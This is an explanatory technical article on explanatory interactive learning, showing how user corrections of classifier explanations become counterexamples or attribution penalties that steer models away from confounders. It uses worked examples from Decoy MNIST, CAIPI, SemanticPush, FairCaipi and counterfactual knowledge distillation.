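# Correcting a model through its explanations: counterexamples and attribution penalties in explanatory interactive learning

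## What goes wrong in a classifier, and how does feedback on explanations enter training?

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person helps train a machine-learning model by correcting its explanations as well as its labels. The model makes a prediction and presents a map of the input parts that influenced it. The person marks any part that should not have counted, and further training uses the marks. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced the framework under this name. Much of the work since then has concerned image classifiers that reach the correct answer from an irrelevant part of the picture. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a system for reading X-ray scans can score well by using background cues that correlate with the diagnosis but have no causal connection to it.

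### Classifiers, losses and confounders

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. To set them, developers collect labelled inputs and choose a prediction loss, a formula that scores how badly the probabilities fit the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Gradient descent then repeatedly computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

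The loss depends only on the classifier's outputs and the labels, not on how it arrived at those outputs, so the classifier can learn to rely on confounders. A confounder is an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes medical models that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality, image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, and a model of sheet-metal quality that used production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. Some such correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a bird classifier can label many images correctly from the background alone. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a signature.

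The survey calls it a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on a correlation of this kind. It recommends reserving "confounder" for its meaning in causal inference, a common cause of two variables. Most of the XIL literature instead uses "confounder" for the misleading feature itself.

Ordinary testing often misses the problem because the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and contain the same confounder. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, but one of the words it used was "Posting", which belongs to the message header. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A second classifier, trained after many such features were removed by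 hand, scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0% compared with 57.3% for the original. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse classifier. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) found the same weakness in a neural network they trained on the same newsgroups. It also reached 94% accuracy, and it treated "edu", a fragment of e-mail addresses, as evidence of atheism.

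### Why labels leave the choice of feature open

A model with two input features is enough to see the difficulty. It computes a score, called the logit,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and turns it into the probability of class 1 by the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let x₁ be the relevant feature and x₂ the confounder. Take weights w = (1, 2), an input x = (1, 1) and a true label of 1. Then z = 3 and p = 0.953, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.049. The prediction is correct and confident, and two thirds of the logit comes from the confounder.

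Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The logit becomes (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the loss depends on the two weights only through their sum. The weights (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 3) all have the same loss on every example, and adding more examples of this kind cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ only when the confounder stops following the label. On the input (1, −1), where the relevant feature still indicates class 1, the weights (3, 0) again give a probability of 0.953. The weights (1, 2) give z = −1 and a probability of 0.269, so the model misclassifies the input.

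In the two-feature model, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its starting value. Real networks, however, can be biased towards one of several equally predictive rules. In 2017 Ross and colleagues built a set of tiny colour images in which two independent rules each separated the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the other class satisfied neither rule. Their network learned the corner rule every time, whatever its random starting weights. They suggested that it might be the easier rule, since four corners can match in 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24.

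*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this kind of behaviour for a simple network with two layers of weights, both trained by SGD. Each input consists of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority of examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and to 0 on the minority, where it does not. This happens even with roughly the amount of data from which the same network would learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

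The proof also shows why this happens. Early in training, the parts of the weights that respond to the shortcut and to XOR both grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a large head start. It soon classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, so their loss and gradients become small and the XOR part nearly stops growing. This result is stronger than the two-feature example because the labels of the minority examples do contain evidence against the shortcut, though too little of it. When LaBonte and Muthukumar weakened the correlation in simulations, some neurons did learn XOR, while others still carried the shortcut.

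SGD does not always settle on the confounder. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that encoded the label, and then tested the trained networks on images where digit and pixel disagreed. With SGD, the final network followed the digit more often than the pixel. With Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the update equally large in all the directions it changes, the final network followed the pixel more often, on identical training data. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage. The two papers are compatible if SGD first picks up whichever feature is stronger in the data, whether or not it is the relevant one.

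*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias as a form of data compression: as the data grows, a network switches from a simple feature to a complex one only when the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity. If the simple feature fits every training label, the complex one cannot improve prediction on that data, so on this account more data of the same kind would never make the network switch.

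These influences (the starting point, the optimiser, the brightness of a pixel) are unrelated to what the person wants the classifier to learn. A better analysis of the same data would not always find the relevant feature either, because relevance depends on the task. The 2024 survey gives the example of sorting bird photographs by habitat, where the background is relevant and the bird is the confounder. The missing information has to come from outside the labelled data, and in XIL a person supplies it.

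### Decoy MNIST

To test whether a correction works, researchers need a dataset with a known confounder. The standard one is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made in 2017 from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. They placed a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of every image, regardless of the label. In the training images, the patch's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the label, so a 0 has a white patch (255) and a 9 has a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. A network can therefore predict every training label from the patch's sixteen pixels without using the digit, but it loses accuracy on the test images if it does.

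Ross and colleagues' network, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, its training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but its test accuracy fell to 55%. That is still far better than guessing among ten digits, which they attribute partly to the shade rule not being very simple and the digits not being very complex.

Later work found the same effect with a smaller drop. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) used a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Its accuracy on the Decoy MNIST test set was 78.9%, compared with 98.8% without the patches. On a version with pictures of clothing instead of digits, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 58.3%.

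This dataset is easier to work with than real ones. The patch is never part of the digit, its outline is exact, and a program can produce a perfect mask for every image. A mask is a grid of zeros and ones over the input, where 1 marks a part the user calls irrelevant.

### Three ways to compute an attribution

A person needs to know that the network uses the patch before they can object to it. Most XIL methods rely on attributions for this, which are scores for how much each part of an input influenced the prediction. Three methods of computing attributions recur in the literature.

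Input gradients are the simplest attribution method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the size of each weight measures the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all of them. A large derivative means that a small change in the pixel would change the score a great deal. For the two-feature model, the input gradient of the logit is (1, 2) at every input. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times as large, or (0.045, 0.090) at the input (1, 1), and it shrinks further as the model becomes more confident. Ross and colleagues list as a limitation that input gradients can be too small to be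 informative far from the boundary between classes. Input gradients also describe how the model responds to small changes, which is not always what a user means by importance.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box and needs no derivatives. For an image, it first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random selections of patches to make many variants of the image, and records the model's output for each one. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present. Variants closer to the original count more in the fit, and only a few weights may be non-zero. These weights are the explanation. On the logit of the two-feature model, with "absent" meaning a value of zero, LIME would recover the weights 1 and 2 exactly. But removing patches will not reveal that a model classifies a photograph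 as "retro" because of its sepia tint, and no linear fit will be faithful where the model is strongly non-linear even near the input. LIME is also slow. In 2017, Ross and colleagues timed it at 1.54 seconds for a Decoy MNIST image, compared with 0.000045 seconds for input gradients, a difference that matters if training has to recompute the explanations repeatedly.

Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network. The layers of such a network produce feature maps, which are grids of values that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell, and average these derivatives over each map to get one weight per map. They add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero, which leaves the places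 that count in favour of the class:

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ, and map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where y is the class score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the usual reason for accepting the loss of detail: maps of pixel gradients tend to be noisy, and the later layers carry more information about the class. For a confounder as small as the patch in Decoy MNIST the coarseness is a real drawback, and Friedrich and colleagues found that it prevented a precise reading of the maps. The method also requires feature maps, so it has nothing to say about the two-feature model.

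Explanations like these can help people notice a confounder. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw the LIME explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues found that both LIME and input gradients revealed the patch, for instance in an image of a 7 that the network had classified as a 3. But the methods do not always agree. Friedrich and colleagues later found that Grad-CAM maps did not highlight the corner for a network whose test accuracy clearly showed that it used the patch.

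### The loop, and what a user can meet in it

Friedrich and colleagues divide XIL into four steps, which repeat until the budget for interaction runs out or the model is good enough.

1. **Select.** The system picks an example from a pool that still lacks a label, an explanation or both. It can pick at random, let the user choose, or use a rule such as taking the examples about which the model is least certain.
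2. **Explain.** The model predicts a label, and an attribution method produces a map for that prediction. Teso and Kersting advise leaving this step out for the first few rounds, since the explanations of a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse the user.
3. **Obtain.** The user checks the label and the map and returns corrections. For the map, the correction is usually a mask over the irrelevant parts. Some methods ask for the relevant parts instead, but Friedrich and colleagues argue that people generally find it easier to say what is wrong.
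4. **Revise.** Training resumes with the corrections included.

Without the explanations, this is active learning, an older technique for choosing the most informative examples to label when only a limited number can be labelled. Explanations let the user check the model's reasons as well as its predictions, and Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. If the prediction and the explanation are both correct, the model is right for the right reasons, and the user doesn't need to do anything. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting assume the explanation is also wrong but do not ask the user to correct it. If the prediction is correct but the explanation rests on an irrelevant part of the input, the model is right for the wrong reasons, and the user marks that part.

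A wrong prediction needs no new kind of feedback, because in the two-feature model the correct label moves the weights away from the confounder even though it doesn't identify the confounder. For a single example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)x, where y is the true label. The weights (1, 2) misclassify the input (1, −1), which has label 1, with p = 0.269. The derivative is then (−0.731, 0.731), so a step of gradient descent raises w₁ and lowers w₂, the confounder's weight.

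For the original input (1, 1), also with label 1, p = 0.953 and the derivative is (−0.047, −0.047). The step is about fifteen times smaller, and it raises both weights equally. A user who only confirms the label here slightly strengthens the model's dependence on the confounder. More generally, Friedrich and colleagues note that feedback on labels can correct a model only where its prediction is wrong. When the model is right for the wrong reasons, the label already matches the output, so the user has to object through some other kind of feedback.

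Such cases may also be hard to find. Teso and Kersting note that rules for selecting uncertain examples tend to pick inputs the model is likely to get wrong. Such rules would select an input predicted with a probability of 0.953 late, and a model that relies on a confounder can be confident on nearly all of its training data.

The simplest remedy would be to delete the part the user marked as irrelevant from the data. This worked for Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning struck out words that a newsgroup classifier should not use, and the retrained classifiers did better on the fresh web pages. Deletion is harder with images, because the same pixel can belong to the patch in one picture and to the background in the next. Ross and colleagues also objected that people's marks may be imprecise, so discouraging the model from using the marked parts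 is safer than removing them. A user of a deep network also cannot simply lower the weight of an irrelevant feature, as users could in EluciDebug, an early e-mail sorting system that let people adjust the importance of individual words.

That leaves two main ways to use the marks, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) sorts most methods for debugging a model under one or the other. The first is to add counterexamples to the training data. These are copies of the input with the marked part altered and the correct label kept. The second is to add an attribution penalty to the loss. This term grows with the attribution on the marked part, as in the "right for the right reasons" (RRR) loss of Ross and colleagues.

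Teso and Kersting chose counterexamples because these work with any model and any explanation method, but acknowledged that constraints on the input gradient might be more effective in practice. In the two-feature model, counterexamples add training examples in which x₁ and x₂ differ, so the weights (3, 0) and (1, 2) no longer fit the data equally well. A penalty leaves the data unchanged and gives (1, 2) a higher loss than (3, 0).

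## How is a user's correction turned into counterexamples?

In XIL, a counterexample is a copy of an input whose explanation the user has rejected, with the part the user marked as irrelevant altered and the correct label kept. A model that relies on the irrelevant part will tend to misclassify the copy, and training on the copy reduces that reliance. Outside this literature, "counterexample" could also mean the original input, which exposes the wrong explanation, but XIL papers usually call that input the query.

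A counterfactual explanation is also an altered input, but its purpose is to explain, so an algorithm looks for an alteration that changes the model's prediction. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of Marie, a loan applicant whom a classifier rates as a high credit risk. Changing "female" to "male" in her record changes the prediction to low risk, which shows that the classifier uses her sex. This altered record is the counterfactual explanation. A user who objects can turn it into a counterexample by adding it to the training data with the label "high risk", which records that the correct answer stays the same.

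### The CAIPI algorithm

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, call their method CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail with lime in it, because it explains predictions with LIME. It starts with a small labelled set L, a large unlabelled pool U and a budget of T rounds. The algorithm has thirteen lines:

1. Fit a model f to L.
2. Start the loop.
3. Select an informative input x from U. This is the query.
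4. Compute the prediction ŷ = f(x).
5. Compute an explanation ẑ of that prediction.
6. Show x, ŷ and ẑ to the user.
7. Obtain the correct label y and a correction C.
8. Convert C into counterexamples.
9. Add the query with its label, and all the counterexamples, to L.
10. Remove the query from U, along with any counterexample that happens to be there.
11. Fit f again on the enlarged L.
12. Go back to line 3 unless the budget has run out or f is good enough.
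13. Return f.

The correction in line 7 is a set of components, such as words in a text or patches in an image:

C = {j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the user believes component j is irrelevant},

where wⱼ is the weight of component j in the LIME explanation. The user supplies C only when the model is right for the wrong reasons. The condition |wⱼ| > 0 means that the user can object only to what LIME has shown. If the model uses a component that LIME leaves out, that component cannot enter C.

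For every component j in C, line 8 makes c copies of the query, where the developer chooses c for the application. Each copy differs from the query only in component j. Teso and Kersting list three possible replacements for that component: random values, an alternative value, or its value in another training example of the same class. This gives c times |C| copies in total, so three marked components and c = 5 give fifteen.

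The choice of replacement matters. If x₂, the confounder of the two-feature model, equals 1 in every training example of class 1, a value borrowed from that class is also 1, and the copy is identical to the query. Borrowing works better when the component varies within the class. In Decoy MNIST, a given corner contains the patch in some images of a digit and plain background in others.

The size of the components also matters. If each of the sixteen pixels in a decoy patch were a separate component, every copy would still have fifteen pixels of the original shade, and the model could still predict the label from them. Teso and Kersting avoided this in their decoy experiment by randomising the whole patch at once.

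Each copy receives the predicted label ŷ, which is correct for the original example because the user makes a correction only when the prediction is right. The copies may carry false labels, however, if the user marks a component that does matter. Some tasks also limit the possible replacements. In Teso and Kersting's sudoku example, the random numbers in the marked cells have to be consistent with the predicted label.

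### The two-feature model with counterexamples

The model from the previous section has weights (1, 2) and classifies the input (1, 1) correctly, but two thirds of the logit comes from the confounder x₂. Suppose the user marks x₂, and the program makes two copies of the input, one with x₂ = 0 and one with x₂ = −1, both with the label 1. The formula (p − y)x again gives the derivatives.

| Example | z | p | Loss | Derivative for w₁ | Derivative for w₂ |
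|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query (1, 1) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Copy (1, 0) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0 |
| Copy (1, −1) | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Sum | | | 1.675 | −1.05 | +0.68 |

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so training on all three examples raises w₁ and lowers w₂. One step of size 1 changes the weights from (1, 2) to about (2.05, 1.32). The model had misclassified the input (1, −1) but now assigns the correct class a probability of 0.675.

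Further steps continue in the same direction. For any fixed w₁, the total loss over the three examples is the same for w₂ and −w₂, and lowest at w₂ = 0. The gradient that moves w₂ toward zero shrinks as w₁ grows, because all three losses approach zero.

Of the two copies, only the one in which the confounder indicates the wrong class lowers w₂ directly. The other copy deletes the confounder by setting x₂ = 0, so it has no effect on w₂. If it were the only copy, the derivatives would sum to −0.32 for w₁ and −0.05 for w₂, and the step would still raise the confounder's weight slightly. The model would learn to classify inputs without the confounder, and the confounder's share of the logit would fall from 67% to 61%, but the model would still misclassify an input with a misleading confounder.

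### The max-margin argument

Teso and Kersting justify the method mathematically for linear max-margin classifiers, the kind that a support vector machine (SVM) learns. In this setting the labels are +1 and −1, φ(x) is the vector of feature values, w is the vector of weights, and ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Leaving aside a constant term, training finds the smallest weights for which

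y⟨w, φ(x)⟩ ≥ 1

holds for every training example. The examples for which the two sides are equal lie on the margin, and they alone determine the solution.

If the second feature is irrelevant, the most direct correction would be to require ⟨w, (0, 1)⟩ = 0. This makes w orthogonal to the direction in which only the second feature changes, so its weight is zero. Counterexamples approximate this requirement. For each copy x̄ᵢ of the query x, the correction vector δᵢ = φ(x̄ᵢ) − φ(x) describes what the alteration changed. Any two copies on the margin have the same value of ⟨w, φ(x̄)⟩, because they have the same label. Subtracting one from the other gives

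⟨w, δᵢ − δⱼ⟩ = 0.

The weights are therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two correction vectors, and that difference involves only the features that the alterations changed.

In the two-feature model, the copies (1, 0) and (1, −1) have the correction vectors (0, −1) and (0, −2). These vectors differ by (0, 1), so w₂ must be zero if both copies lie on the margin. The query alone requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are (0.5, 0.5). Adding the two copies changes the weights to (1, 0), which puts both copies on the margin. A max-margin classifier would reach the same weights with the deletion copy alone, since that copy requires w₁ ≥ 1. A single gradient step from the weights (1, 2) did not make this correction.

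Copies away from the margin have no effect. For example, the copy (1, 2), which strengthens the confounder, requires w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, which the weights (0.5, 0.5) already satisfy. Teso and Kersting suggested in a footnote to their 2018 preprint that making only the copies that influence the current model might be more efficient, but left this for future work. The argument also assumes that a linear model can separate the classes perfectly. For a deep network, whose features change during training, the argument is at most an analogy.

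### The experiments of 2019

Apart from a questionnaire for 17 students, Teso and Kersting used simulated users, who always gave correct labels and marked every irrelevant component in the explanation.

Their largest experiment involved no interaction. They added decoy patches like those of Ross and colleagues to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. They then made c counterexamples for every training image by randomising the patch, and trained a network with Ross and colleagues' settings. For comparison, they trained another network with the input-gradient penalty.

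| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

A single counterexample per image brought most of the improvement. With three, the network still scored slightly below one trained with the penalty, and with five it scored half a percentage point higher. The published table gives averages without their spread, so a gap this small is not enough to tell which method is better. Five counterexamples per image also make the training set six times as large, whereas the penalty adds no images. The improvement does show that the counterexamples changed the network's behaviour, because the patches in the test images have random shades and so cannot help the network classify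 them.

For the colours task, Teso and Kersting used the tiny images of Ross and colleagues, in which the corner rule and the top-row rule predict the label equally well. They chose one rule as correct, had the simulated user reject pixels that the rule does not involve, and checked whether the model then relied more on that rule. The models were linear SVMs with one feature for each of the 300 pairs of pixels, indicating whether the two pixels had the same colour. In the counterexamples, the rejected pixels took on every alternative colour consistent with the label.

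The outcome depended on how the SVM kept its weights small. An L1 SVM penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set most of them to zero. Without corrections, it tended towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer weights. With corrections in favour of the corner rule, it shifted clearly towards that rule, and with corrections in favour of the top row, it learned the top-row rule faster. An L2 SVM penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small ones. It continued to use both rules, and the counterexamples had little effect on it. Teso and Kersting conclude that corrections can steer a model towards a concept if the model can capture that concept clearly.

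This result is somewhat at odds with the max-margin argument, because the L2 SVM is the classifier that the argument describes. The choice of features may be the reason. Recolouring one pixel can change up to 24 of the pairwise features at once. Orthogonality to such a change only requires the affected weights to cancel in the sum, so individual weights need not be zero.

The last experiment returned to the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, with logistic regression as the model. Teso and Kersting removed the headers and footers, which contained the most obvious confounders. A feature-selection method picked roughly one fifth of the words as relevant, and they used these words as the standard for a good explanation. They made the counterexamples with a technique for text that Omar Zaidan and colleagues had proposed in 2007, instead of the three replacement rules. With corrections,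 the explanations agreed better with the chosen words throughout training, on both the queries and the test posts. The published paper reports only this agreement and refers readers to its longer version for the accuracy. The newsgroup result is weaker evidence than the decoy experiment because it concerns the explanations and involves no known confounder.

### Medical images without a planted confounder

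*CAIPI in Practice* (Slany, Ott and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for medical staff and adds a graphical interface. The user outlines the part of the image that the prediction should depend on. The program cuts this part out, scales, rotates and moves it at random, and adds the result to the training data as a counterexample. Everything outside the outline is removed, so the user doesn't have to identify each irrelevant part. The adapted method also lets users correct the explanations of wrong predictions, which the original algorithm ignores.

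They tested this on telling chest scans from abdominal scans and pullovers from T-shirts. A small convolutional network started with 100 labelled images and received one more in each of 100 rounds, with 0, 1, 3 or 5 counterexamples per correction. On the scans, when users corrected only correct predictions, the best accuracy was 96.0% with no counterexamples, 95.4% with one, 94.5% with three and 96.8% with five. Correcting wrong predictions as well made no consistent difference. The explanations did not clearly improve either, measured by their overlap with regions the researchers had annotated.

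Slany and colleagues point out that, unlike Teso and Kersting, they had not planted a confounder. Active learning without counterexamples already did so well that there was hardly anything left to correct. Their counterexamples may also have been unhelpful, since these copies moved the object around the frame while the test images showed it near the centre. With only 200 original images, the network matched one trained on 14,000 scans, which reached 94.7%. But it did so without counterexamples too, so it needed fewer images because of how the images to label were chosen.

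These results are compatible with the decoy experiment. They suggest that counterexamples help when a confounder is misleading the model, but should not be expected to raise accuracy in general. In a later version, Slany replaced the cut-out images with ones from a generative model to make them more plausible.

### Adding what the model missed

Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, call CAIPI's feedback "destructive" because the user can remove irrelevant words but cannot point out relevant ones the model has missed. They also object that CAIPI treats words separately, although a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and that it represents each word only as present or absent. Deleting single words can produce texts unlike any real document, and a model trained on such texts may generalise badly. CAIPI also accepts a correction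 only when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, and active learning may seldom select such cases.

*Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2024) raises a different objection, that CAIPI cannot state analytically how an explanation should change at the level of features. In the two-feature model, for example, none of the copies specifies that w₂ should be zero, so the model has to infer this from examples.

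Kiefer and colleagues propose an alternative, SemanticPush, which works with topics instead of single words. A topic model first learns which words tend to occur together in the collection, and the explanations consist of these topics. If the prediction is correct but rests partly on a wrong topic, the program removes that topic and adds words from a relevant topic that the classifier has missed. If the prediction is wrong, the program writes new documents for both the true and the predicted class.

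In one example, the classifier had filed a news report about the purchase of a company called Forrest Gold under "gold" instead of "acquisition". For the true class, the correction strengthens the topic of mergers and acquisitions, removes the topic of assets and deposits, and adds a topic about key figures. The program then samples words from the corrected mixture of topics to make new training documents.

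An experiment compared the methods on two collections of news articles over 200 rounds, with a simulated expert and ten counterexamples per round. With a classifier built from decision trees, SemanticPush clearly outperformed the others and reached about 90% of its final score within 50 rounds. The original form of CAIPI did not consistently beat active learning without corrections. Its explanations were no better. On one collection, they contained 68.3% of the words that the expert considered relevant, compared with 69.0% for active learning and 71.1% for SemanticPush.

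This differs from the 2019 newsgroup result, though the classifiers and tasks differ as well. SemanticPush also learns from wrong predictions, so this isn't a pure comparison of adding with deleting. Kiefer and colleagues extended CAIPI to wrong predictions by generating documents from relevant words. The extended version did better than the original, but still worse than SemanticPush with the tree-based classifier.

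### Slany's generalisation

Slany restates CAIPI so that it applies to other kinds of data, especially tables. In this version, a counterexample must strengthen the link between the relevant features and the label, weaken the link between the irrelevant features and the label, and have the same correct label as the query. Slany leaves open how to produce such a counterexample, so each application can use its own procedure.

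One application, FairCaipi, treats a person's sex as the irrelevant feature in credit decisions. In Slany's data, 72% of the men and 65% of the women were labelled "low risk". When the classifier rates a woman as high risk partly because of her sex, the program adds copies of her record with the sex changed to male and the "high risk" label kept. For a man rated as low risk, it adds copies of his record with the sex changed to female and the "low risk" label kept. According to Slany, this reduced bias more than an established method that reweights the training data.

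Slany also examined whether more counterexamples are always better. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, Slany proves that counterexamples do not make a tree less likely to split the data on a relevant feature. But they do not guarantee fewer errors, and they may not help when the query is unlike the rest of the data. The proof assumes that irrelevant features are uncorrelated with the label. A confounder violates this assumption by definition, and Slany lists this among the limitations.

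The effect of the number of copies varied across four tabular datasets with artificial labels. With five copies per correction, the false-negative rate fell from 11.4% to 7.8% on heart-disease data but rose from 4.1% to 4.6% on credit data. Both changes are smaller than the variation between the five runs. Slany then added a filter that makes no copies for queries far from the other data. The filter improved many results, but on one dataset the error rates were identical to those without counterexamples, which suggests that it had rejected nearly all the counterexamples.

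Too many copies would reduce the original data to a tiny share of the training set, and the model would forget what it had learned from that data. With too few, the corrections may carry too little weight to affect later predictions, which Slany calls "catastrophic feedback forgetting". The thesis gives no rule for choosing the best number.

In another variant, a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, writes the counterexamples. The prompt contains the query and specifies how many copies to write. A separate program checks each copy against logical rules, some of them learned from the labelled data, and discards any copy that breaks one. The language model can also translate a broken rule into plain English, and the program adds the translation to the instructions for the next round.

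To test this, Slany added a feature to five tabular datasets that matched the label in most training examples. A valid counterexample had to set this feature to 0 or 1, whichever differed from the label, but the initial instructions deliberately allowed any whole number from 0 to 10. Without the logical check, between 0% and 13% of the copies were valid. With it, the share rose to 91% on the credit data and 89% on a census dataset, but only to 3% on a dataset of tumour measurements. The low starting figures are weak evidence of how reliable the language model is, since a random choice among the eleven permitted numbers would be valid about 9% of the time.

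The check improved the classifiers much less than it improved the counterexamples. On the credit data, the share of correct explanations rose from 35% without counterexamples to 37% with unchecked ones and 46% with checked ones, while precision barely changed, from 61% to 62%. On most of the other datasets, the check made almost no difference. Slany's explanation is that an invalid value, such as a 7 that is impossible in the real data, can break the link between a feature and the label as well as a valid one can.

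## How can a generative model produce the counterexamples?

Replacing a marked part by rule works when the confounder occupies its own part of the input, such as the grey patch in Decoy MNIST, but some confounders have no separate part to replace. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that classifies ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop. (A Clever Hans predictor is a model that relies on a confounder, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) Toxicologists count primordial and growing follicles in rat tissue to test whether a chemical harms reproduction. A primordial follicle has one layer of granulosa cells, and a growing follicle has more. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the model relied on size.

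Masking doesn't help here because filling part of the picture with noise damages the follicle without making it smaller. A useful counterexample would show the same cell layers in a follicle of a different size, so producing one requires redrawing the follicle.

Attributions may not reveal such a confounder. Bender and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels. The maps did not highlight the cell layers, but they also did not show what the model was using instead. Counterfactual explanations showed that it was using follicle size, because the algorithm enlarged the follicle to change the prediction from "primordial" to "growing". A shift in colour or brightness causes a similar problem, since the attribution covers the whole image. Even for a copyright tag in one corner, a map cannot show whether the model responds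 to the tag's presence or its transparency.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

A counterfactual explanation is already an altered image, so it can also serve as training data. This is the idea of Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed from the 2023 version. It needs a trained classifier (the student), a labelled dataset, an image generator and a teacher who can recognise the true class of an altered image. One round has five steps:

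1. Take an image x with label y and choose a different target label.
2. Alter x with the generator until the student predicts the target label.
3. Ask the teacher whether the relevant feature has changed. If it has, the result is a true counterfactual. If only something else has changed, it is a false counterfactual.
4. Add each false counterfactual to the training data with its original label y.
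5. After going through the dataset, retrain the student and decide whether to run another round.

A false counterfactual with its original label is a counterexample in the XIL sense. The search finds the irrelevant part, so nobody has to mark it, and the teacher only judges which class the new picture shows.

In the text of the 2025 paper, step 4 also adds true counterfactuals to the training data, with the target label, but in Algorithm 1 it adds only the false ones. The 2023 algorithm added both, so the text may be left over from that version. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) say they discard true counterfactuals because these usually resemble images already abundant in the dataset.

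The two-feature model shows why the search tends to change the confounder. Its weights are (1, 2), and the input (1, 1) has the label 1. Suppose the search stops once the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.8, the threshold in the 2023 experiments. The logit has to fall from 3 to −1.39. This takes a change of 2.19 if only the confounder changes, moving x₂ from 1 to −1.19, but 4.39 if only the relevant feature changes. A search for the smallest alteration therefore changes the confounder. The teacher sees that x₁ is still 1 and keeps the label. On this new example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.80, +0.95), so one gradient step of size 1 moves them from (1, 2) to (1.80, 1.05).

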